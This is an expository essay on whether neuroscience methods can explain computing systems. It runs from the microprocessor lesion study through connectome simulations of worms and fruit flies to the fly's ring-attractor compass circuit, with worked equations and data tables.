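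It is tempting to call a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong a Donkey Kong transistor. The reasoning has three steps:

1. With this transistor stuck on, Donkey Kong fails to draw its first picture and the other games succeed.
2. Donkey Kong therefore needs the transistor to work properly while it starts up.
3. The transistor's function is therefore specific to Donkey Kong.

The second step follows from the first, because the lesion is the only change and the simulation has no randomness, so the same lesion always has the same result. The third step does not follow, because the transistor helps to carry out a general operation that any program can use. masswerk.at's *6502 "Illegal" Opcodes Demystified* counts 56 documented instructions for the chip. If Donkey Kong uses one of them before its first picture and the other two games don't, a fault in a circuit that only this instruction needs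 will stop Donkey Kong alone. The same can happen if all three games use the same adder, but only Donkey Kong adds two numbers for which the fault gives a wrong answer.

In both cases, "stops only Donkey Kong" describes the three programs as much as the transistor. A fourth game might fail too, so the label would be a poor guide in the prediction test. The opposite mistake is to assume that the 1,565 transistors whose lesions had no effect do nothing. Some may serve operations that none of the games used at the start, and others may have backups. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) illustrates the second possibility with an artificial system that has pairs of redundant parts. Disabling either part of a pair has little effect, but disabling both removes the function.

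Researchers have long used the same reasoning in studies of brain damage. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (2018) gives the example of H.M., a patient who could hardly form new memories after surgeons removed tissue that included most of his hippocampus. Researchers inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories. This is a claim of the second kind, about what memory depends on, and it does not establish what the hippocampus computes.

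Neurologists often seek stronger evidence from a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task A but not task B and another does the reverse. Two transistors would form a double dissociation if disabling one stopped only Donkey Kong and disabling the other stopped only Space Invaders, yet neither is specialised for a game. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) notes that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks without separate modules.

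Jonas and Kording think that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Suppose it only adds pairs of numbers, and the experimenter checks the sums. A fault that loses the carry from the fours column turns 5 + 6 into 3 instead of 11, but 1 + 2 still gives 3. Over many sums, the answer is 8 too low whenever that column should have produced a carry, and correct otherwise. The experimenter could then work out what the faulty part does and predict its effect on sums not yet tried. But to design the task, the experimenter has to know or guess that the chip adds, and be able to make it do nothing else. In animals, it is very hard to find a behaviour for which the brain uses only one kind of computation.

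### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording accept that the comparison calls for caution, because a small team designed the 6502 over a few years, whereas brains evolved. But many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has far fewer modules than the human brain, and only one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. They conclude that if a method fails on the chip, researchers need an independent reason to trust it on brains.

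Chips are also brittle. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, points out that a damaged processor tends either to crash or to run normally, while damage to a brain often changes behaviour slightly, which may be more informative. But brain lesions can also be confusing. Benster describes an experiment by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues in which destroying cells in an area thought to be important for swimming made young zebrafish swim more often. Jonas and Kording add that losing a single neuron can have marked effects in worms and flies. Some of the brittleness in their results came from their measure, which recorded only whether a picture appeared.

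A third objection is that a processor is general-purpose. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), SelfAwarePatterns doubts that brains have anything like the separate layer of software that runs on a chip. Jonas and Kording reply that brains also contain many modules that can change how they respond to inputs. This only partly answers the objection. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the program, so no study of the chip's wiring could have found them, whereas much of what an animal has learned is in the strengths of its synapses. The failure to find a Donkey Kong transistor is therefore weak evidence about whether brains have parts for particular tasks. But the methods also failed to find the adder and the decoder, which are in the wiring.

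Jonas and Kording concede much of the complaint that they used the methods naively, and they describe their own use that way. They chose standard techniques that graduate students learn and studied only how the games start up. They accept that a wider range of programs and newer methods might have revealed more.

Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University objected to the comparison in Communications of the ACM, arguing that one group's failure with a chip doesn't show that a whole field that has spent decades developing its own tools and theories will fail with the brain. But he agreed that more data would not be enough, and compared the situation to astronomy before Newton, when observers had recorded the planets' motions but could not explain them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly attributes the failure to the lack of a prior theory of which structures do which jobs. Jonas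 and Kording themselves say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them.

### Later attempts

Newer methods have done better at finding causes. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) disturbed transistors one at a time and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. In one stretch of activity, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were true cause-and-effect pairs. They trained a neural network to recognise such pairs from ordinary recordings of half the transistors during Donkey Kong, then tested it on the other half. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.48, against 0.13 for Granger causality. Without further training, it scored 0.44 on Pitfall and 0.49 on Space Invaders.

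This is a clear improvement, and the method transfers across games. However, training it required thousands of disturbances whose results the experimenters already knew, and it recovers links between transistors but does not identify modules such as adders. The links also change over time. The same transistor affected a large part of the chip at one moment and hardly anything at another, so even a perfect list of causes would need to specify when each one applies.

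Lesion methods have improved too. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a small network that plays Space Invaders and scores 337 on average, against 148 for random play. Removing the unit for "no action" barely affected the score, but cutting that unit's connection to itself did more harm than any other single cut. The connection normally inhibits the unit, so without it the unit became overactive and the player froze. Removing the whole unit did less harm because the player then could not freeze.

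Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore removed parts in many combinations and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the average change in performance from adding the part, taken over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose a machine scores 100 if it has at least one of two backup parts and 0 if it has neither. Removing one part alone changes nothing, so single lesions give both a value of 0. Whichever part is added first raises the score by 100 and the second adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 50. By this measure, the "no action" unit was the most important in the Space Invaders network. Fakhar and Hilgetag stress that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes. They worked out the loop's role by examining the activity of the units around it.

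Other researchers have taken up the proposal to test methods on systems whose workings are known. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists the 6502 simulator among its datasets for testing causal methods. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, recommends artificial networks for the same purpose because experimenters can observe and alter every part. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a formal standard of success close to the control test, based on the smallest changes to a circuit needed to make it behave as desired. Replacing the whole system with one that behaves that way might not meet this standard.

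Engineers who inspect chips for security flaws and hidden sabotage have gone furthest in recovering a processor's structure from its wiring. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on the subject. A typical analysis starts with a list of gates and their connections. Software groups gates that probably handle the digits of the same number, for example because the same control signal drives them. It then compares each group with a library of known circuits, such as adders, and can prove mathematically that a group computes the same function as the library version. Registers that store a chip's current step are recognisable by loops in the wiring, because the next step depends on the present one. *RELIC-GNN* (2025) uses a neural network to find such registers in circuits with millions of gates.

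These methods succeed where clustering alone did not because they start from knowledge of what engineers build. Someone who knows what adders do and what they tend to look like can find one in a wiring map. But no software yet carries out the whole analysis, and human experts still have to interpret the recovered algorithm. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers, largely because most had published no code or data. Neuroscientists have no comparable library of circuits to search for, and as Benster points out, they don't know whether the brain divides into a hierarchy of modules.

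## Simulating worm and fly brains from their wiring diagrams

The microprocessor's wiring map was enough to run its games because the chip has one type of transistor and engineers know how it behaves. A connectome maps all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, but not how the neurons behave. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* recounts a public debate in 2012 in which the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung argued that such a map could reveal the brain's computations. Anthony Movshon replied that even a complete map would not show how a brain turns electrical signals into thought and behaviour. Since then, researchers have built simulations from connectomes and compared them with living animals.

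### The worm's wiring and its signals

The oldest connectome is that of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a small nematode worm. By 1986 biologists had mapped its 302 neurons from electron microscope images, but *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that this map had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly.

The map shows which neurons touch, but often not how strongly one affects another or whether it excites or inhibits it. Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured these effects directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the others in the head. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head.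 In 6% of these pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

Randi and colleagues then simulated the same experiment from the connectome, using gene activity to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit. Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, however, the agreement was poor. They scored it with R², which compares the errors of a prediction with the errors of simply guessing the average:

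R² = 1 − (squared errors of the prediction ÷ squared errors of guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1. The simulation scored below 0, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Fitting the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements helped, but agreement remained poor as long as the simulation could use only connections in the map.

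One reason is that neurons also release molecules that drift to other cells without crossing a synapse. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that, based on those connections, should hardly have reacted. In mutant worms that cannot release such molecules normally, the responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way.

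The simulation's assumptions about timing and strength could also be wrong, and the experimental worms were less active than normal ones. But neither the results for RID nor the finding that many directly connected pairs failed to respond depends on a simulation. The measured map was also better than the anatomy at predicting which neurons tend to be active together in an undisturbed worm. Drifting molecules may matter less in larger brains, where they have farther to travel.

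### From a fly connectome to a simulation

The fruit fly *Drosophila* has a much larger brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 of its neurons using the FlyWire connectome, which contains about 50 million synapses. The number of synapses between two neurons gave the strength of their connection. Software had already predicted which neurotransmitter (signalling chemical) each neuron releases, and this gave the sign, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. Every neuron then followed the same simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

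dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it has recently received. Each spike from a connected neuron changes g by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, after a short delay. The input fades within a few milliseconds, and the voltage leaks back towards rest. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and resets.

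If a resting neuron receives one spike through 100 excitatory synapses, its input jumps by 27.5 millivolts. But the input fades quickly and the voltage responds slowly, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to spike, which would take a single incoming spike through about 160 synapses or several smaller inputs close together.

The only free parameter is the strength per synapse, 0.275 millivolts. The other constants come from earlier recordings and models. The simulation leaves out neurons' shapes, electrical synapses, chemical signals that diffuse between neurons, and internal states such as hunger. Every simulated neuron is silent until it receives input.

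### What the 95% figure counts

Shiu and colleagues focused on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Driving the simulated sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire in every run. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in one of 100 runs.

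For a broader test, they activated 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and checked whether the proboscis segment lifted. They compared the results with whether MN9 fired in the simulation.

| | Segment lifted in flies | Segment did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Simulation predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The simulation was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. This figure covers only yes-or-no predictions about whether switching on one type of neuron produces one particular movement. Answering "no" every time would have scored 87%, because only 14 types produce the movement. The ten correct predictions out of 11 in the top row are more impressive, since a type picked at random would have had only a 13% chance of producing the movement. The simulation was right on 91% of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, and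 on 84% of those outside this screen.

Some of these predictions were new. Researchers had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to attraction to low levels of salt. In the simulation these neurons inhibited feeding, though less strongly than bitter-sensing ones. Experiments confirmed both points. Activating the Ir94e neurons made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar, but only activating the bitter-sensing neurons stopped them responding to strong sugar. The simulation also did fairly well on a version of the control test. Of six types of neuron that were necessary for the response to water in the simulation, five reduced the response when silenced in flies.

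The failures have identifiable causes. A neuron called Phantom probably makes flies extend the proboscis by inhibiting another neuron that normally suppresses the movement. In the simulation, neurons without input are silent, so this second neuron is already inactive and activating Phantom does nothing. Another neuron, Usnea, seems to rely on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that also disrupted the predictions for the worm.

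### Fitting the unknown parameters to a task

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues combined the wiring with a hypothesis at Marr's computational level. They assumed that much of the fly's visual system serves to detect motion, and looked for neuron properties that would let the measured wiring do this.

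Lappalainen and colleagues' network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types. Neurons of the same type share properties, which reduces the unknown parameters to 734. Without the connectome, there would have been more than a million. They used backpropagation to train 50 versions of the network to estimate motion in video clips. A small extra network produced the estimate from the neurons' activity, but it received only the activity at a single moment, so it could not detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings of real neurons.

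Lappalainen and colleagues then compared the ten best versions with results from 26 earlier studies. The typical prediction across the ten was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference for light or dark was already known. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion. Networks with the full wiring but random neuron properties still predicted preferences for light or dark well, but not preferences for direction. Trained networks that had only the connections between cell types, without the detailed wiring, did poorly. Predicting both kinds of preference well therefore required the detailed wiring as well as training on the task.

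The map and the task together allowed more than one solution. The 50 networks fell into three groups according to how one subtype of motion detector, T4c, responded. It preferred upward motion in the first group, as in real flies, and downward motion in the second, and had no preference in the third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct group did only slightly better than the others. The first two groups also differed in which of two input cells responded to light and which to dark. A researcher who measured T4c's preferred direction could therefore rule out the wrong groups and infer the input cells' preferences.

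Later recordings suggest limits to this approach. Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier told The Transmitter that cell types with partly similar connections did not necessarily respond to similar images. Clandinin thinks simulations built from connectomes may give a sketch of what a brain region does without being reliable about each cell.

### The embodied fly and the digital sphinx

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The first multi behavior brain upload*, attributed the behaviour to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". It also described the 95% figure as accuracy in predicting motor behaviour, and Futurism repeated the claim.

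Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more cautious. The brain is the simulation that Shiu, who now works at Eon, built with colleagues. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing physics-based model with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events such as contact with sugar into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain and reads a few output neurons. Some of these control steering and speed, and others control grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, turn these signals into leg movements. Eon chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. It also added the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues, but described its activity as somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour.

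The simulated brain could therefore make the body walk or turn without controlling the individual leg movements. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, which supports brain emulation, objected that ready-made walking routines can turn even noisy signals into convincing steps. In *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the system is not a full copy of a fly.

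Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues posted *The digital sphinx*. They connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a fly's body. The body sent sensory signals to the worm network, and an artificial network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more reward, to train this artificial network to reproduce the movements of real flies. The fly walked, even though the simulated neurons were those of an animal without legs.

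This control shows why lifelike behaviour can be weak evidence for a brain model. By Bayes' rule, seeing the fly walk should change the odds that its brain model is correct as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of walking if the model is correct ÷ chance of walking if it is wrong)

Suppose training produces good walking 95% of the time with a correct brain and 90% of the time with a wrong one. Good walking is then only about 1.06 times as likely with a correct brain, so it is very weak evidence that the brain is correct. It would be strong evidence only if wrong brains usually failed to walk well.

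The sphinx is not an exact test of Eon's fly, because Eon chose its links by hand and used controllers that could already produce walking. The public reviews of *The digital sphinx* also identify gaps in the experiment. Brunton's group suggested that a random network would work equally well, but had not tried one. A worm crawls by bending rhythmically, so its circuits might supply a rhythm useful for walking. One reviewer asked how, if the brain had come from a fly, anyone could have told from the trained model alone that it was meaningless. It would help to compare the activity inside the model with recordings from the animal, as Shiu and Lappalainen did, and to run the same body with the wrong wiring.

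### An untrained brain and nerve cord

Training can make it hard to tell what the wiring contributes, even when the wiring comes from the animal being simulated. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the fly's connectome as the architecture of a controller and trained it by reinforcement learning to move a simulated body. The wiring can evidently support such a controller, but training may have given the model's neurons properties that a real fly's neurons lack.

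Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) therefore did not train their network in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used a newer map, which *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes as the first to unite an adult fly's brain with its nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. Their network has 172,433 neurons and keeps the parameters of Shiu and colleagues, including the synapse strength that Shiu's group had chosen so that sugar would activate MN9.

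They first tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, using criteria written down in advance. As a control, they rewired the network at random while keeping each neuron's sign (excitatory or inhibitory) and its number of incoming and outgoing connections. Seven pathways passed, including the ones for sugar and bitter taste and two from the eyes to the neuron that triggers an escape jump. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input. The escape neuron failed to activate the motor neuron for jumping because in real flies the signal passes mainly through electrical synapses, which the map omits. Adding the missing link by hand restored the pathway.

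Passing the test did not always mean realistic behaviour. Two of the seven pathways steer the fly, and the test only required them to affect the legs on the correct side more than those on the other. In the simulated body, the extra activity would turn the fly the wrong way. A real fly turns by reducing the activity of the legs on one side, which is impossible in a network whose leg neurons are already silent.

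Minnick and colleagues then put the network in the NeuroMechFly body and ran 20 simulated flies through nine walled arenas with 32 odour sources in total.

| Condition | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body (the insect learning centre) | 11% |
| Rewired network | 18% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |

In another test, they recorded the leg commands of successful flies and replayed them from a slightly different starting direction, ignoring the network's output. Flies with replayed commands reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% for flies that could still respond to their senses. The successful flies were therefore not following a fixed sequence of steps that happened to work.

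A hand-written rule calculates the fly's turns, which makes the 95% less impressive. The rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right, then multiplies the result by what Minnick and colleagues call the valence. This is the activity of mushroom-body neurons that promote approach, minus the activity of those that promote avoidance, on an adjusted scale. The valence averaged 1.41 with the measured wiring and 0.11 in the rewired network. In a separate arena with three odour sources, flies without a mushroom body reached none. When Minnick and colleagues fixed the valence at 1.44, these flies reached all three every time, and the rewired flies reached 2.55 on average. The wiring's main contribution to finding the odour was a signal to approach, which a constant could replace. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that the connectome computes the turn.

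The simulated flies could also learn to avoid an odour, but not by associating it with punishment. When a simulated punishment signal weakened certain connections in the mushroom body, the valence fell to −0.33 and none of the 20 flies reached the source, but the signal had almost the same effect without the odour. In the simulation, 68% of the neurons that store odour memories responded to any odour, compared with 5–10% in real flies, and most stayed active after the odour had gone. Minnick and colleagues had to reduce the strength of one class of synapse to 15% before the flies learned only when the odour and the punishment came together.

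Rewired controls can also show which properties depend on the exact wiring. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (Therianos, 2026) simulated a fly larva's connectome without fitting any neuron properties and compared it with 1,000 rewired versions. The overall response was almost equally strong in both. But when only a few input neurons were active, activity spread through a fifth of the real network but two thirds of a rewired one. In this simulation, the exact connections affected where signals went more than how strong they were.

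### Why the same wiring can behave differently

Suppose two neurons excite each other, and each multiplies its input by a factor that doesn't appear in the connectome. If the factors are 0.9 and 0.8, a signal that goes round the loop returns at 72% of its original strength and soon dies out. If they are 1.2 and 1.1, it returns at 132% and grows, even though the wiring diagram is the same. A recording from the first neuron alone would reveal the product of the factors, and so whether activity in the second neuron fades or grows.

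*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) develops a theory of this problem for larger networks. It uses an artificial "teacher" network in place of a real nervous system, and a "student" network with the same connections but different neuron properties, which learns to reproduce the teacher's activity. The connections often didn't determine the activity, even in networks that perform a specific task. Adding recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could solve this, so that the student also matched the unrecorded neurons. According to a talk summary on the seminar site World Wide (2024), the theory can also show which neurons are most useful to record first.

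This would make the missing data much easier to collect, because nobody would have to record from every neuron. But the theory assumes that the connectome contains all the relevant connections. In the worm, some signals bypass the synapses, and fitting the strengths of the known connections was not enough.

### What a perfect simulation would explain

Suppose researchers filled all these gaps and built a simulation that matched every spike in one living fly, in any situation. It would pass the prediction test. It would also help with control, because experiments on it would be quick and inexpensive. Shiu and colleagues, for example, silenced 200 simulated neurons one at a time to find those that matter most for feeding. But someone who wanted to stop a fly from feeding without affecting its walking would still have to try one change after another, unless they understood the circuit well enough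 to narrow the search.

If engineers could connect the simulation to a fly's body, it might replace the brain, but like a copied network, it could work without anyone understanding it. The simulation would do worst on the transfer test. Wiring differs slightly from fly to fly, and Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that models required to copy one connectome exactly may miss general principles of computation.

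A simulation is more useful for understanding when it leads to a simpler account. For example, one group of touch-sensitive neurons in the fly's antenna has 78 synapses onto a neuron that triggers grooming, yet hardly activates it. Shiu and colleagues found a likely reason in their simulation, where the touch neurons also activate three inhibitory neurons that connect to the grooming neuron. When the researchers silenced these three in the simulation, the touch neurons could activate the grooming neuron. Experimenters can test this explanation in a fly and look for the same arrangement in other circuits.

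Some explanations also require facts from outside the brain. The simulation shows how bitter taste can stop a fly from eating sugar, but to explain why a fly benefits from having such a circuit, we need to know that bitter substances are often poisonous.

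## The fly's compass: a brain circuit explained at all three levels

A small circuit near the centre of the fly's brain keeps track of which way the fly is facing. Researchers can now describe the problem it solves, the algorithm it follows and many of the cells that carry the algorithm out. Much of this explanation came before the circuit's wiring was mapped, whereas the whole-brain simulations started with the wiring and left most of the explaining for later.

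An insect can check its direction against landmarks. When it can't see any, it has to add up its own turns. The brainstem network that aims the eyes adds up velocity in much the same way, except that a heading returns to its starting value after a full turn. An animal faces only one way at a time, so the brain should hold only one estimate. The estimate has to last while the animal stands still and change by the right amount when it turns. Errors accumulate over many turns, so landmarks should correct the estimate whenever they are in view.

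### A bump of activity on a ring

A ring attractor is an algorithm that meets these requirements. We can picture its neurons in a circle, each standing for one direction. Each neuron excites those with similar directions and inhibits those with very different ones. This produces a single "bump" of active neurons, whose position on the ring is the estimate. Excitation keeps the bump going without outside input, and inhibition prevents a second bump from forming. An attractor is a state that a system returns to after a disturbance. This system has one for every direction, and together they form a ring.

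Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, describe a simple ring attractor with a rate equation, which gives the speed at which each neuron's input changes:

τ dh_j/dt = −h_j + (1/N) Σ_k (W_jk + v S_jk) r_k + c

W_jk = J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k)

S_jk = sin(θ_j − θ_k)

- h_j is the input to neuron j, and τ sets how quickly it changes. The term −h_j makes the input fade if nothing renews it.
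- r_k is the activity of neuron k, which equals h_k if that is positive and 0 otherwise.
- N is the number of neurons, and θ_j is the direction that neuron j stands for.
- W_jk is the effect of neuron k on neuron j when the fly is not turning. J_E sets the strength of the local excitation, and J_I, a negative number, adds the same inhibition everywhere.
- v is the turning velocity. S_jk makes each active neuron excite the neurons on one side of it and inhibit those on the other, so a turn pushes the bump round.
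- c is a constant input to every neuron.

Suppose the ring has six neurons, 60 degrees apart, with J_E = 4, J_I = −1 and c = 2. Each neuron then affects itself with a weight of 3, its neighbours with 1, the neurons two places away with −3 and the opposite neuron with −5. A bump centred on 0° has activities of 3, 6 and 3. The middle neuron receives (3 × 6 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 3)/6 + 2 = 6, which keeps its activity at 6. The neuron at 120° receives −3, so it stays silent.

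Now the fly makes a slow 60-degree turn. The turning term raises the activity of the neuron at 60° and lowers that of the neuron at 300°, and the bump moves roughly as follows:

| Centre of bump | Neuron at 300° | Neuron at 0° | Neuron at 60° | Neuron at 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 11° | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 30° | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 49° | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 60° | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

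If the fly stops turning at any point, v becomes zero and the bump stays where it is, because every row of the table satisfies the equation without the turning term. This means the ring can store directions that fall between its neurons.

### From rodents to flies

Theorists developed this idea in the 1990s to explain head-direction cells in rodents, which are neurons that fire when the animal's head points in a particular direction. They could not check the idea against the actual wiring, because in mammals these cells seem to lie in several brain areas, and nobody could measure the connections between them.

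In 2015, Seelig and Jayaraman's *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* made the idea visible in flies. The flies walked on a floating ball with their heads fixed, inside a virtual-reality arena. Their compass neurons, called EPG neurons, glowed more brightly when active. Each has branches in one wedge of a doughnut-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body. A single bump of activity moved round the doughnut as the fly turned.

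A more complex scene still produced one bump of about the same width, and so did two identical stripes, which suggests that the bump was not a picture of what the fly saw. The bump also followed the fly's turns in complete darkness, although errors built up. When a fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes stayed in place for more than 30 seconds.

These recordings fit a ring attractor, but the compass neurons might have been copying activity from elsewhere. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this by making the neurons respond to laser light. Shining the laser on one part of the ring created a new bump there, and the old one disappeared. Once the laser was off, the artificial bump shrank to a natural size and persisted. The compass neurons must therefore help maintain the estimate.

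The same experiments helped distinguish between rival models. In a simple winner-take-all circuit, where neurons compete but neighbours do not excite one another, a bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away. In darkness, however, the artificial bumps drifted gradually to nearby positions. Kim and colleagues then compared two kinds of ring attractor. In a global model, one neuron's effect on another varies as a cosine around the whole ring, and making the bump jump further takes stronger stimulation. In a local model, only close neighbours excite one another, and the stimulation needed is the same for any distance. The laser power needed did not differ significantly between jumps of 90 and 180 degrees, which favours the local model.

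The equation above uses the global model's cosine connection pattern, so it captures the algorithm but doesn't describe the fly's connections exactly. Noorman and colleagues found that networks with other connection patterns can also hold a bump without drift.

### The cells that move the bump

The theory also required neurons that move the bump round the ring. In 2017 two groups described suitable cells, now called PEN neurons. They receive signals from the compass neurons and connect back to them slightly further round the ring. One set connects clockwise and the other anticlockwise. When the fly turns, one set becomes more active than the other, and the bump moves towards the neurons that the more active set excites. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017) reports that the compass needs PEN neurons to track heading properly in the dark, and that stimulating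 them shifts the bump predictably.

*The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring Attractor* (2020) then checked the theory against wiring reconstructed from electron microscope images. The circuit contained the connections that theorists had proposed for holding the bump, shifting it and tying it to visual cues. Landmark signals arrive through another group of neurons, called ring neurons.

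Later experiments showed that flies act on the estimate. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, researchers briefly stimulated PEN neurons while flies held a steady course, which made the bump jump. The flies typically soon turned in the direction that moved the bump back, and in 40% of trials the bump returned to its original position. This is good evidence under the control test, because the experimenters changed one internal variable and the behaviour changed as the theory predicts.

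The account of the cells is still incomplete. Both the ring neurons and a group called Δ7 can supply the inhibition, and *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* compares simulations of each arrangement. In the simulations, the bump should usually have jumped to follow a landmark that moved to the opposite side of the ring, but with most parameter settings it never did.

### How so few neurons can hold a smooth heading

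The fly has fewer than 50 compass neurons, in eight groups spaced 45 degrees apart, yet the bump can track heading to within a few degrees. Theorists had expected the bump in such a small ring to drift to the nearest of several preferred positions when the fly stood still, stay there during slow turns and move unevenly during faster ones.

Noorman and colleagues looked for these signs in flies walking in the dark. The bump did not settle at preferred positions, and in several flies it followed slow turns well. Seelig and Jayaraman had earlier seen it miss very small or slow turns. But walking on a ball with its head fixed may itself interfere with a fly's compass, so it is hard to know how accurate the circuit is in a fly that moves freely.

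According to Janelia, the research campus where she worked, Noorman set out to prove that a small network could not form a ring attractor. She and her colleagues found instead that the dips disappear at particular strengths of local excitation. A ring of N neurons has N − 3 such strengths, so four neurons are enough to form a ring attractor. For six neurons the strengths are 12, 4 and 2.4, which is why the ring in the example, with J_E = 4, could stop anywhere. With J_E = 3, it would have six resting places.

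The need for such precise tuning makes a small ring fragile. If J_E falls by 1%, from 4 to 3.96, an off-centre bump in the six-neuron ring slides back towards the nearest resting place, losing 1% of its remaining displacement in each interval τ. After 40 intervals it has lost about a third. Larger rings tolerate proportionally larger tuning errors and are less sensitive to noise. Noorman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fly relies on such exact tuning.

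### One fly's settings on another fly's wiring

In October 2026, *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) clearly showed the drawback of fine tuning. Yad and Nabila built artificial networks from the compass wiring of four flies. They trained the properties that wiring leaves open, such as how strongly each neuron affects others, so that the networks would remember a direction for 40 time steps. The successful networks were off by only 0.3 to 1.6 degrees on the wiring they were trained with.

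Yad and Nabila then transferred each network's trained settings to the matching neurons in another fly's wiring. The typical error rose to between 82 and 92 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing.

The controls suggest fine tuning rather than a different kind of compass in every fly. Changing all the weights by 1% raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees, even on a network's own wiring. Settings trained on one reconstruction of a fly also did badly on another reconstruction of the same fly that included more of its weak connections. Yad and Nabila tested only whether the networks could hold a heading, so the result is not direct evidence about turning.

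In *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics*, Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues (2024) averaged the synapse counts over the eight groups of neurons to make the ring symmetrical. They then multiplied the counts by four scale factors, one for each type of connection within and between the compass and Δ7 neurons. With suitable factors, the wiring gave an exact ring attractor. When they varied the synapse counts by up to about 90%, they could almost always restore the ring attractor by choosing new factors. Yad and Nabila report that the same approach works for all four connectomes when fitted to each one separately.

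The two results are compatible because a ring attractor requires a certain relation between numbers, and the numbers themselves can differ from fly to fly. Suppose, in a much simplified compass, that activity persists only if the number of synapses in a loop times the strength of each equals 1. A fly with 50 synapses needs a strength of 0.02, and a fly with 40 needs 0.025. If the second fly's synapses had a strength of 0.02, the product would be 0.8 and the activity would die away. Biswas and colleagues suggest that a living brain may keep adjusting its own scale factors through feedback.

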